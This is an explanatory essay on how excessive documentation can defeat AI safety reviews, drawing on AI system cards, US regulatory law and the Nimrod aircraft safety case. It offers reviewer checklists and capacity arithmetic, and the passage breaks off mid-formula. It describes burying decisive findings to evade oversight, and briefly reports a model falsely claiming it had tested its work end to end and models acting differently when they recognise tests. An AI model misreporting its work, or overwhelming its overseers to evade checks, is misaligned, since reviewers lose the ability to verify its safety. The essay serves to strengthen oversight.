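# Document Flooding in AI Safety Reviews: How Too Much Information Defeats Oversight and How to Prevent It

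## AI safety reviews and how much there is to read

Companies that build advanced AI systems write documents to explain why those systems are safe enough to use. In an AI safety review, people who did not write the document check it, so that someone can decide whether to release a system, restrict it or keep it running. The check can fail simply because there is more to read than the reviewers have time for. Document flooding means giving reviewers so much material that they cannot find or check the information the decision depends on, whether or not the submitter (the company or person whose documents are under review) intended it.

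Flooding has no fixed page threshold because it depends on who is reading and how much time they have. A file that thirty specialists could check in about three months may be too much for three people to check in one month.

### Safety cases, system cards and risk reports

The safety case comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it before a major decision, such as whether to deploy a model. An internal or outside reviewer then examines it, and it goes to the decision-makers, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the safety case and makes the decision.

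A safety case has four parts. In the scope, the developer specifies the system and the conditions of its use. The objectives are the safety requirements. Buhl and colleagues give the example of requiring that a system have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments are claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives, and the evidence is whatever supports those claims, mostly test results. For the systems of 2024, the paper sketches an "inability argument", which claims that the system lacks the capabilities to cause serious harm even if it tried.

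That argument no longer covers the strongest models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November 2026 OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A case for releasing such a model has to rest on its safeguards, so the developer must document both what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold.

Buhl and colleagues insist that, in a safety case, the developer must explain why the relevant information is sufficient, not just collect it. They treat the system as unsafe until the explanation is convincing. They also report an existing criticism that safety cases create false assurance because they are hard to write well and hard to review, and they list review capacity among the unsolved problems.

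A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. It informs the decision whether to release the model, to whom and with which protections. A good example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with filters against high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave Mythos 5, with the relevant filters lifted, to a small number of trusted partners. It also had to judge whether the model crossed a threshold called CB-2, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic decided that it did not, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, so a reviewer with time to check only one thing in the card might well choose this judgment.

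A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the risks from its models, not tied to one release. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The reports address whether the company's precautions still match what its models can do, including models it uses only in-house. The February edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers each route to harm separately and sets out its argument about sabotage as numbered claims. This makes a risk report more like a safety case than most system cards are.

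Reviewers often need several of these documents at once. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as "low", where it had earlier called it "very low". The card referred readers to the August risk report for the discussion, so anyone who wants to test the rating has to open that report too. For an April model, Anthropic covered this risk in a third document, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), and added page numbers three days after publication.

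### Who reads them

Internal reviewers usually see the most. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released a trial version of the risk report with two reviews, one by colleagues at Anthropic and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic removed passages that could aid misuse or reveal commercial information from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), but it showed them to METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team and asked both to comment on the removals.

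An external review is an assessment by people outside the organisation that wrote the document. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is an example. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. After reviewing a single section of the report, along with non-public material, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

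Outside testing before a release is narrower. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days, worked unpaid, and let Anthropic review and edit its summary before signing off on the final text. METR stated that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic writes in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the same model that external testing was consistent with its own determination about AI research capabilities. The two statements are compatible, but a reader with time only for the summary will probably think the outside test showed more than METR claimed. The text that METR (2026) contributed to the Mythos 5.2 card was already dated in November. It recorded observations from 23 September, and METR directed readers to a newer assessment that drew on much more internal information.

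Government institutes also test models. The UK AI Security Institute examined Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and its findings start on pages 63, 66, 129 and 214 of the card. Buhl and colleagues suggest safety cases as a way for regulators to assess compliance with future rules.

Most of the public relies on journalists and bloggers to read these reports for them. Most coverage of the August 2026 risk report led with the misalignment rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Next Web suggests that the most serious finding was instead the one in its headline, which Anthropic had disclosed in Section 4. This is one outlet's judgment, but it shows how much a hurried reader's impression depends on which pages they open first.

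### How long the documents are

In September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, in the newsletter Free Systems. A model card is similar to a system card but often shorter. The 22 documents total roughly 476,000 words, or about 21,600 each. The system cards average about 30,700 words, so the other documents must be much shorter. Anthropic's cards are the longest on average. OpenAI's longest, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' online index, *Model Cards*.

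*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives the length of the June 2026 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card as 319 pages. Anthropic's revised version of 25 June ends on page 317.

| Part of the card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changelog, summary, contents, introduction | 14 |
| Evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing severe risks | 42 |
| Cybersecurity | 12 |
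| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 |
| Agentic safety (misuse and hijacking of models that act through software) | 11 |
| Alignment assessment | 119 |
| Model welfare | 34 |
| Capabilities | 56 |
| Appendix | 11 |

The judgments about thresholds such as CB-2 take up 42 pages, or 13% of the card. In the other 275 pages, the cybersecurity chapter supports the decision to offer Fable 5 to everyone, and the alignment chapter supports the rating of misalignment risk. A safety reviewer would probably have little use for most of the 56 pages of capability scores, or for the list of blocked websites at the end.

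A document this long is hard to keep consistent, even for its authors. For its first sixteen days, the card gave two ratings of alignment risk: "low" in the summary and "very low" in Section 2.4, where Anthropic sets out the assessment. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. Until then, people who read only the summary got a different answer to one of the card's main questions than people who read Section 2.4 did.

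The August risk report adds 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE, which brings the total for the two documents to 503. New documents also arrive quickly. Of the 28 models in the Free Systems index, 24 have release dates between February and September 2026, an average of three a month. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong commentary on the September card, puts the usual length of cards for Anthropic's top models at 200 pages or more. Two more major cards came out in November, OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol and Anthropic's for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released its two models on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

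In an invented example, three people have 30 working days to review a 300-page report of 100,000 words, with 2,000 pages of appendices and 50,000 test transcripts. The report is slightly shorter than the June card, and the number of transcripts is modest by current standards. For comparison, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives asked the company, in a follow-up letter about security incidents, which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered.

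### Where the excess comes from

Document flooding has three origins: deliberate burying, defensive over-inclusion and accretion. They can produce files that look identical from outside.

People suspect deliberate burying first. A submitter who knows of an unfavourable finding surrounds it with other material, or scatters it over several places, hoping that reviewers will miss it. To establish this, a reviewer needs evidence of what the submitter knew and intended, which the file rarely contains.

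Authors who include too much to protect themselves need no such plan. Mowshowitz writes that many things have to be in OpenAI's November card "in case something goes wrong", although they look exactly as one would expect. Authors will have to answer for leaving out a result that later matters, but including a hundred that never matter does them almost no harm, because the extra work falls on readers. Readers also add to the pressure to include more. The letter from Rep. Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic had failed to answer fully, and a company that receives such letters will sensibly put more into its next report.

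Safety documents grow with each version because staff start from the last one and add the new tests, and nobody has the job of deleting the old ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) says only that the model training section of Anthropic's November card has "no meaningful differences" from previous iterations. The June commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* mentions "very similar documents" for three earlier models, and its author chose to gloss over whatever had changed little. Some repetition is useful because it lets a newcomer read one card without its predecessors, but a returning reviewer has to hunt for the new sentences among the old.

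Length by itself doesn't prove bad intent. In the June card, Anthropic spends 36 pages on the reliability of its own alignment assessment, including the possibility that the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. It also describes five cases in which the model fell short of a human researcher, including one where the model said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. A company trying to hide bad news would have little reason to write those pages. Publishing little doesn't show good faith either. According to Campsie and colleagues, xAI published no extensive card for any of its Grok models before Grok 4.6, which left outsiders with very little to check. Whether longer reports improve transparency overall is a separate dispute, which matters most for length limits.

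The remedy for excess length depends on its cause. When a document has grown by accretion, a list of changes since the last version solves most of the problem. When authors include too much to protect themselves, the reviewing body can assure them that they will not be blamed later for leaving out routine results or keeping them available on request. Neither measure stops a submitter who is burying something, and a change list can even help one, since reviewers who skip the "unchanged" sections will not notice an alteration there. A duty to point out unfavourable findings, with a penalty for failing to do so, deters burying. Reviewers who cannot tell which cause they face can still ask for the change list and compare a random sample of the supposedly unchanged sections with the previous version.

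## How extra documents weaken a review

Extra documents can weaken a review even when every page in them is accurate. The legal scholar Wagner (2010) explains in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* how this happens in US environmental regulation, where companies and campaign groups send an agency their views before it makes a rule. She calls the main cause "filter failure", meaning that nothing in the process makes the senders sort and shorten their material first, so the agency has to do it.

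### How the rules reward excess

A US agency that wants to make a rule must publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone and "consider" them. Appeals courts limit the length of briefs, but the law sets no limit on comments, and commenters pay none of the cost of reading them.

Court decisions push both companies and agencies to write more. A company that leaves an objection out of its comments usually cannot raise it in court later, and judges tend to disregard objections that lack detail. A sensible lawyer therefore includes every objection, with full documentation. The agency also has reason to write at length, because a court may send a rule back if the agency has not answered a significant comment. The statute calls for a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but Wagner found no case in which a court rejected a rule because that statement was too long or too technical.

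Each of these choices is reasonable, but together they produce a file that few people have the resources to read. A manufacturer cares about a few rules and can pay specialists to follow them. An environmental group has a stake in almost all of the 300 or more rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes each year, so it has to give up on many of them. When it does, nobody is left to tell the agency which of the industry's points are weak. Wagner uses the term "information capture" for one side gaining control of a decision through the amount of information and the cost of dealing with it. This can happen unintentionally, but some people do it on purpose. She quotes a 1978 book by Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam, which advises firms that have to hand over something damaging to "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material".

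A mid-1990s EPA rule on toxic vapours from chemical storage tanks required most tanks to have lids with tight seals. One of the company's own employees had to inspect the seals visually once a year, although the agency could have required continuous monitors or regular checks with a gas detector. A company that found a leak had 45 days to fix it and could give itself two extensions of up to 30 days each.

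The tank section was part of a 223-page package with more than 100 disputed issues. At over 195,000 words, the package was almost twice as long as the report in the example submission. Twenty-two companies and trade associations commented on the tank section, compared with two public interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. The agency never explained the lenient inspections, and the final rule gives no sign that anyone objected. Wagner guesses that the smaller side could not keep up, and the record is consistent with that.

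She also collects figures on who takes part in EPA rules:

| Measure | Industry | Public interest side |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded contacts with the EPA before it proposed an air pollution rule | 153 | 0.7 |
| Share of comments on those rules | over 76% | 5%, including state and local regulators |
| Share of hazardous waste rules in which the group took part | 96% | 44% (national environmental groups) |

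Between proposing an air pollution rule and finalizing it, the agency made on average more than ten changes that weakened the rule and two that strengthened it.

These figures show that industry dominated, but not that volume was the cause, because industry also had more money and more inside knowledge. Wagner accepts that nobody can separate the effect of excess information from that of other factors, such as small agency budgets. The air pollution figures come from a study that she and two colleagues had not yet published. She also says that rules that attract public attention can escape the problem. Another legal scholar, Steven Croley, is more optimistic and argues that groups with opposing interests will correct one another's claims. Wagner replies that the right to respond is little use to a group that cannot afford to read the file.

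In an AI safety review, the conditions this process leads to are often present from the start. One well-informed party supplies the file, and there may be no opponent to point out its weak parts.

### Proposed reforms

Wagner suggests several remedies. Agencies could cap the length of comments and make senders verify their data. Courts could trust a rule more if all sides had helped make it, and examine it closely if an affected group had lacked the means to take part. The government could fund advocates for those groups. Companies could challenge rivals' more harmful products, which would give well-informed people a reason to find the important information. In her boldest proposal, "policy in the raw", a small team inside the agency would write the first draft without any contact with outside interests or the agency's own lawyers.

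In *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the environmental lawyer Learner (2011) accepts the diagnosis but not all the remedies. He expects the change to court review to take many years, and asks how judges would measure an imbalance. He rejects "policy in the raw" as secretive and probably unlawful, and doubts that any team of experts is truly neutral. He likes the idea of paying for advocates, because states such as Michigan and Wisconsin have long funded consumer and environmental groups in utility cases.

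Learner also objects that Wagner partly treats the agency as an overwhelmed referee. He argues that many agencies exist to protect the public and should run the process with that aim. They can narrow the issues early, as trial judges do, and train their staff to do the same. He advises advocates not to answer every point an opponent makes, and notes that experienced appeal lawyers almost never argue more than three points.

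A team reviewing an AI safety submission can follow this advice by deciding, before it opens the appendices, which questions will settle the case. This requires no change in the law. But the advice is based on Learner's professional experience, and it assumes that reviewers can identify those questions.

### Why a submitter may overload reviewers on purpose

In US rulemaking, the law rewards people for supplying excess information. *Attention manipulation and information overload* (Persson, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show that excess can benefit whoever supplies it even when no court punishes omissions, as long as the reader's attention is limited.

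The model has a buyer and a seller who tells her only true things. The buyer gains G if the product turns out well and loses L if it turns out badly. Without further information, she buys only if the chance of a good outcome is above L/(G + L). If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, that chance has to be above 90%. She can learn more by studying aspects of the product, but she has time for only two, and it takes effort to find out which aspects matter.

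Suppose the buyer is inclined to buy, and one aspect of the product could change her mind. The seller would rather not mention it, but the law requires him to. He can comply and also disclose many aspects that do not matter. If the buyer studies two aspects at random, her chance of studying the one that matters is 10% when there are 20 and 1% when there are 200. She could check each one for relevance first, but with enough of them that is no longer worth the effort. As the cost of adding items falls towards zero, the seller adds more, and the buyer ends up deciding as if the disclosure law did not exist.

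The result reverses if the buyer is inclined to refuse. The seller then needs her to learn something good, so he keeps things simple and explains them well. In a safety review, a submitter can gain by confusing the reviewers if the release goes ahead on a fixed date unless they object. If the submitter has to convince them first, as Buhl and colleagues propose for safety cases, confusion works against the submitter. Even then, the submitter has a reason to explain only the favourable parts clearly.

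Persson also considers many sellers competing for one buyer's attention. When sending a message is expensive, only sellers with good offers do it, and the buyer benefits from having more of them to choose from. As messages get cheaper, sellers with poor offers join in. The buyer screens them at first, but eventually gives up and picks at random. She receives more messages but takes in less. Sellers have no reason to hold back, because the crowding mostly harms other people. They also have less reason to improve their offers, since the buyer can no longer find the good ones.

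Persson's argument can be reconciled with Wagner's call for more parties to take part, because Persson's sellers each talk about their own product, while the opponents in a rulemaking argue about the same rule. An outside tester saves reviewers work by telling them that a result on page 900 contradicts the summary, but adds to their work by sending another 200 pages on a different subject.

Persson shows that if a regulator responds to flooding by requiring a short, clear format, a seller can get round the rule by making the product itself more complicated. For example, a landlord can replace part of the rent with separate charges for maintenance, parking, laundry and so on that add up to the same amount. Even if each charge appears in plain language on a standard form, a tenant with time to study only two of them learns little about the total. In the extreme case, the buyer again does no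 better than with no information at all.

AI systems can also become harder to assess in ways that no reporting format can fix. For example, Anthropic had a safety reason for giving Fable 5 and Mythos 5 different filters, but this left reviewers with two sets of safeguards to check.

The model and the evidence Persson cites for it are both about consumers. In experiments by Jacoby and colleagues in the 1970s, people became worse at picking the best product when they had a lot of information, and they spent less time on the information once the amount passed a certain point. The Pew Health Group found that the ten largest US banks had a median of 111 pages of disclosures for a checking account. Safety reviewers are better placed than bank customers because they have training and can often ask the submitter questions, but they also face much longer files.

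### How the odds fall as a file grows

Suppose a 300-page file contains one decisive page, and a reviewer has time to read 100 pages, picked at random. The chance of reading the decisive page is 100/300, or 1/3. If the submitter adds 900 pages, the chance falls to 100/1,200, or 1/12, yet the submitter can still truthfully claim to have disclosed the decisive page.

The chance of finding the evidence falls more steeply when reviewers need to put two pages together, such as a test result and the claim it contradicts. The chance of reading both is about 11% in the shorter file and 0.7% in the longer one, which is sixteen times lower. Repeating the evidence raises the chance of finding it. If any one of four pages in the 1,200-page file would be enough, the chance of reading at least one is 29%.

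Reviewers cannot make up for extra documents by skimming everything. At six minutes a page, a reviewer needs ten hours to read 100 pages. To cover 1,200 pages in the same ten hours, the reviewer can spend only 30 seconds on each, which is too little time to check a calculation or follow an argument.

Real reviewers usually start with the main report rather than reading at random. In the example submission, the report is 300 of the 2,300 pages. If they read only the report, they will miss a decisive page in the appendices, so the position of that page matters more than the submission's total length.

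An index that points to the decisive page lets the reviewer find it almost at once, whether the file has 300 pages or 1,200. If the index points to 100 other pages and the reviewer trusts it, the chance of finding the decisive page in the 1,200-page file drops from 1/12 to zero. A summary works like an index, and it can mislead by accident, as the one in Anthropic's June card did.

Reading a small random sample of pages outside the index gives reviewers some protection against an index that leaves out many unfavourable pages, but very little against one that leaves out a single decisive page. Suppose the index lists 80 pages, and reviewers read those plus 20 picked at random from the remaining 1,120. If the index leaves out 40 unfavourable pages, they have a 52% chance of finding at least one, but if it leaves out only one, their chance of finding it is 1.8%.

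### When reviewers can ignore the extra pages

Extra documents can harm a reader whose attention is limited. In Persson's model of limited attention, a buyer whom the seller floods with information does worse than one who gets the same facts without the padding, though no worse than one who gets no information. Persson accepts that extra information cannot harm a rational reader with unlimited attention, who could throw away 900 of 1,200 pages and be no worse off than if she had received 300.

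A safety review flooded with documents may be worse than no review, because a board that hears that a review took place may trust a conclusion that nobody really checked. Without a review, the board might have been more careful.

The objection also depends on readers knowing which 900 pages to ignore, and finding out takes time. Suppose the reviewer with ten hours can tell from a 30-second glance whether a page deserves a proper reading. Sorting 300 pages takes two and a half hours, which leaves time to read 75 of them properly. Sorting 1,200 pages takes all ten hours and leaves no time to read any. If a five-second glance were enough, the reviewer could sort all 1,200 pages in an hour and 40 minutes and still read 83 of them properly. Whether extra pages do harm depends heavily on how long they take to sort.

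Sorting takes little effort and is reliable when reviewers know what they are looking for and where it should be. Learner recalls that in utility cases in the 1980s and 1990s, campaigners had to demand financial filings from the company and often waited a long time to get them. By 2011 they could get the same filings from a public website with a few keystrokes. Because each filing has a standard name and a fixed place, the other documents on the site don't make it harder to find. Search engines and email filters also make sorting easier, and AI may do the same for safety files.

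Pages are much harder to sort when their importance depends on something elsewhere in the file. For example, a yearly inspection looks like a routine detail unless the reviewer knows that a seal can fail in less than a year. Sorting is also less reliable when the submitter has chosen the extra pages, because those pages may closely resemble the ones that matter.

Some reviewers have to consider everything they receive. The EPA must answer every significant comment, and Wagner cites one rule with 481 commenters that took 1,600 hours of staff time in one week, plus 800 hours from a contractor. Reviewers without such a duty could treat excessive length as a warning sign and refuse the file. But length doesn't prove bad intent, so they would also turn away honest submitters.

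The submitter can usually sort the material with the least effort because it already knows the material. A trade association told the researcher Cary Coglianese, whom Wagner quotes, that its comments to the EPA had filled about a foot and a half of bookshelf. The EPA had to read all of them, but for the appeal court the association had to cut them to 100 pages. It later conceded that many of the issues it had raised were not worth pursuing, and that on those "we were just whining".

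## How the Nimrod safety case missed a fatal hazard

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded before the crew could reach an airfield, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet's safety case, finished about eighteen months earlier, had concluded that the Nimrod was safe.

The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, to find out what had gone wrong. He published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

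### What started the fire

A pipe called the cross-feed duct carried air at about 400 degrees through a closed compartment low in the fuselage. The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969, connected a cooling system to it in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Haddon-Cave found that all three changes played a crucial part. During refuelling, fuel probably overflowed through a valve ahead of the compartment, ran back along the outside of the aircraft, seeped into the compartment through the joints and touched the duct. The crew could not get into the compartment, and it had no fire suppression system.

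According to the British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the valve and the duct both worked as designed. A mechanic looking for broken parts would have found nothing wrong. To find the hazard, someone had to connect a fact about the valve with one about the duct, and finding such combinations is one of the main purposes of a safety case.

### Who wrote the safety case and who checked it

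Work on the safety case began in April 2001, before regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. The work ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two of three phases. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) team that managed the Nimrod did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

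BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", with work still to do, and 30% "Unclassified", without a risk rating. Hazard H73, which covered the duct, was in both groups. Many open entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the MOD team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.

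QinetiQ and the MOD team should both have noticed, but neither did. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that they signed off the case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. QinetiQ had sent a poorly briefed representative and approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The MOD team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully.

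The MOD team then had to rate the hazards that BAE Systems had left open. It classed H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. Army Technology reports that the team's leader later said an explosion in the compartment had been graded "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. The fatal hazard was listed in the file under its own number, and several people had the chance to question it.

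The case also contained errors that people who flew or maintained the aircraft could probably have corrected. The Military Aviation Authority lists these:

| What the authors of the case wrote | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area. | The area had neither. |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only when the engines started. | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning. |
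| Insulation kept the surface of the hot-air ducts cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others. |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006. |

A reviewer could have caught the last error with one division. If the rate applies to the aircraft as a whole, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours a year, which is more than 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. The error about the fire system may have done the most harm, because readers who believe a fire will be put out have less reason to ask how it might start.

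### How much length contributed

Haddon-Cave says the work produced "a large amount of paper", but he gives no page count in the executive summary and does not list length among the reasons the case failed. QinetiQ's staff might have read a shorter set of reports, but they might equally have signed those unread too, since they thought the job was done. Length may have made the open hazards easier to overlook, but the evidence for three other causes is much stronger.

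Outsourcing separated the authors from the people who knew the aircraft. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, helped write the case, and very few there knew it existed. Anyone who wanted to read all of it had to use one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton. A shorter case would probably have repeated the mistake about when the duct was in use, because its authors still would not have asked the crews.

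Almost everyone involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the people preparing the safety case collected documents to confirm what they already believed. In November 2004, four months before work on the case ended, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, by a former specialist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says that nobody considered what this meant for the fleet or its safety case. It adds that the space shuttle Challenger would also have looked safe, judged by its past record, the day before it broke apart.

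Weak scrutiny is the cause most relevant to a reviewer, because better scrutiny could have made up for the other failures. Asking how many hazards were still open would have exposed BAE Systems' silence about them, and nobody needed to read the whole file to ask. Haddon-Cave also describes years of cuts and reorganisation at the MOD, where the logistics organisation had to reduce its costs by 20% in five years. The Nimrod team had a high workload, so a shortage of time may partly explain its failure to check.

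The people who signed the Nimrod safety case did not see the unresolved hazards, although a one-page list would have been enough to show them. This can happen with a file of any size, and Nimrod is therefore a poor example of a review that failed because of page count.

### The Review's criticisms and the SHAPED principles

Haddon-Cave also listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. They were too long, repetitive and obscurely written, and minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. The MOD routinely hired consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, with too little help from its crews and mechanics, and at a cost out of proportion to the risks. For older aircraft, the consultants dug up design papers from decades earlier and ignored the effects of age. Many cases existed only to comply with the rules, and the people writing them argued that an aircraft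 was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked the process and not the content, and the finished documents sat on shelves.

Only the first of these complaints is directly about length. Haddon-Cave attributes some of the reports' bulk to "invoice justification" and says the bulk also gave them a "thud factor".

He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He also proposed six principles with the acronym SHAPED. His 2017 speech lists them without explanation, but his criticisms and other recommendations make clear what each one requires.

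| Principle | What it asks of a document | The problem it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Succinct | Make the argument briefly and without repetition. | Long reports full of impenetrable detail |
| Home-grown | Have the organisation that runs the system write it, with a major role for operators and maintainers. | Consultants with little practical knowledge |
| Accessible | Keep it where the people who need it can find and use it. | Documents on a shelf, or on a single terminal |
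| Proportionate | Match the effort and space to the size of each risk. | Equal treatment of trivial and catastrophic hazards |
| Easy to understand | Write so that users can follow it. | Obscure language |
| Document-lite | Keep supporting paperwork down, with one concise case and one risk register for each type of aircraft. | Collections of old design and compliance papers |

An author can follow all six principles and still leave out the hazard that matters. The principles improve a document when its author is honest and its reader is willing, but none of them provides for an independent check. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) separately calls for "thorough independence" in regulation and auditing, and for a "Questioning Culture" in which people ask "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?"

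"Home-grown" also needs some care when applied to AI, because developers already write most of their own safety documents and have less need of the warning about consultants. The closest equivalent to the missing aircrew would be the engineers who run a model's safeguards every day. A safety case written without talking to them may describe a filter as it was designed and not as it works now.

Haddon-Cave also recommended an article by Tim Kelly of the University of York on seven traps in writing safety cases. Kelly thinks the biggest trap is treating the document, rather than a convincing argument, as the goal. Another is claiming that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and referring the reader to a hazard log that shows a less simple picture. Such a claim could hide a log like the Nimrod's, in which 40% of the hazards were open.

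### What happened after the Review

The UK nuclear industry took up the Review's criticisms, although they were not aimed at it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation put the shortcomings and traps that the Review identified in an appendix to its guide for inspectors, with another appendix on common problems with safety cases. An industry forum published a guide to writing usable safety cases in 2014. In 2017, the Nuclear Industry Association and the Institute of Mechanical Engineers invited Haddon-Cave to address a conference on making nuclear safety cases fit for purpose. The inspectors' guide probably matters most, because an inspector can point to it when telling a company that its case is too hard to use. None of these steps is evidence that nuclear safety cases became shorter.

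Military safety cases remained hard to use. The Military Aviation Authority, which the government set up in 2010, later found that they were "all too often" just stores of evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to the claim of safety, and it blamed good intentions for this. It now distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, a clear and concise document that sets out the argument and summarises the evidence at a particular time. Spending more does not guarantee a shorter document. Consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case were more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101, compared with just over £400,000 for the whole of the first.

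Offshore oil and gas has a longer history with safety cases. British regulations have required them since 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Some offshore safety cases run from 800 to more than 1,000 pages. At six minutes a page, one person would need 100 hours to read 1,000 pages, before checking any of the evidence behind them.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, wrote in his report on the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that railway safety cases also tended to become bureaucratic. He did not want to encourage this, and thought a safety case need only identify the methods used and direct readers to the details.

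Safety cases, like AI developers' reports, get longer over time. When an engineer modifies the equipment, a regulator asks a question or a new standard comes into force, someone adds a few pages. Hardly any event prompts people to remove pages, and a consultant who has to justify an invoice has even less reason to cut.

Deleting text can also be more work than writing it. *Safety Case Development*, a paper by researchers at York, explains that a safety case usually summarises and links results from many other documents. Without good software, people have to check those links by hand. Before removing a paragraph, an editor must find out whether another document depends on it, so leaving it in is easier. The researchers also warn that the volume of detailed analysis can obscure the main argument.

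### Warning signs for a reviewer

These signs come mainly from one failure that investigators studied in hindsight, and sound safety cases may show some of them too. They are reasons to look more closely at part of a submission, not to reject it.

- The summary does not say how many risks are unresolved. Ask the submitter for the number, and for a list of the most serious ones.
- A risk has moved from "not assessed" to "acceptable" without any new evidence. Hazard H73 did this. Compare the ratings with those in earlier drafts, and ask who changed them and why.
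- A broad claim refers to an entire log or appendix. Ask for the exact entries that support it, then look for entries that do not.
- The authors rely on a safeguard that nobody has shown to be in place. Ask to see it working, under the conditions in which people use the system. Anthropic's contractor chats with the bioweapon filters off are a reminder that a safeguard may not cover every use.
- People who operate the system do not recognise the description of it. Show them the relevant pages without the submitter's managers present.
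- A predicted failure rate does not fit the incident records. A rough calculation is often enough to find out.
- The main evidence of safety is that nothing has gone wrong so far. Ask whether the record includes the conditions that could cause the accident, and whether near misses have changed the analysis.
- Minor and catastrophic risks get about the same amount of space. Ask the authors which three risks worry them most, and see how easy those are to find in the document.
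- An earlier reviewer has signed but cannot say what they read. Ask which sections they checked, how long they spent and what they questioned. If they cannot answer, treat those sections as unchecked.

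## Checking whether reviewers have enough time

A shortage of time may be one reason nobody checked the Nimrod safety case properly. A review team can find out before it starts whether it faces the same problem by comparing the work a submission requires with the team's reviewer capacity. Reviewer capacity is the number of hours of competent checking the team can supply before the deadline.

### Comparing the work with the hours

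In the example submission, three people have 30 working days. If each manages six useful hours a day, after meetings, email and breaks, their capacity is 3 × 30 × 6 = 540 hours.

The report and its appendices come to about 800,000 words. At 240 words a minute, one person needs about 56 hours to read them once, and three people need 167 in total. Reading tells the reviewers what the submitter claims, but they have to check the evidence to find out whether the claims hold. Suppose the report cites evidence, such as a test result, in 400 places. A reviewer takes half an hour to follow each citation and judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and a second reviewer repeats the check independently. The team spends 400 × 0.5 × 2 = 400 hours on this, which brings the total to 567 hours, 27 more than it has.

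Reading takes up 31% of the capacity and checking takes up 74%, so checking causes the overrun. A team that counted only reading time would think it had 373 hours to spare.

The same calculation works for any submission:

- capacity = reviewers × working days × useful hours a day
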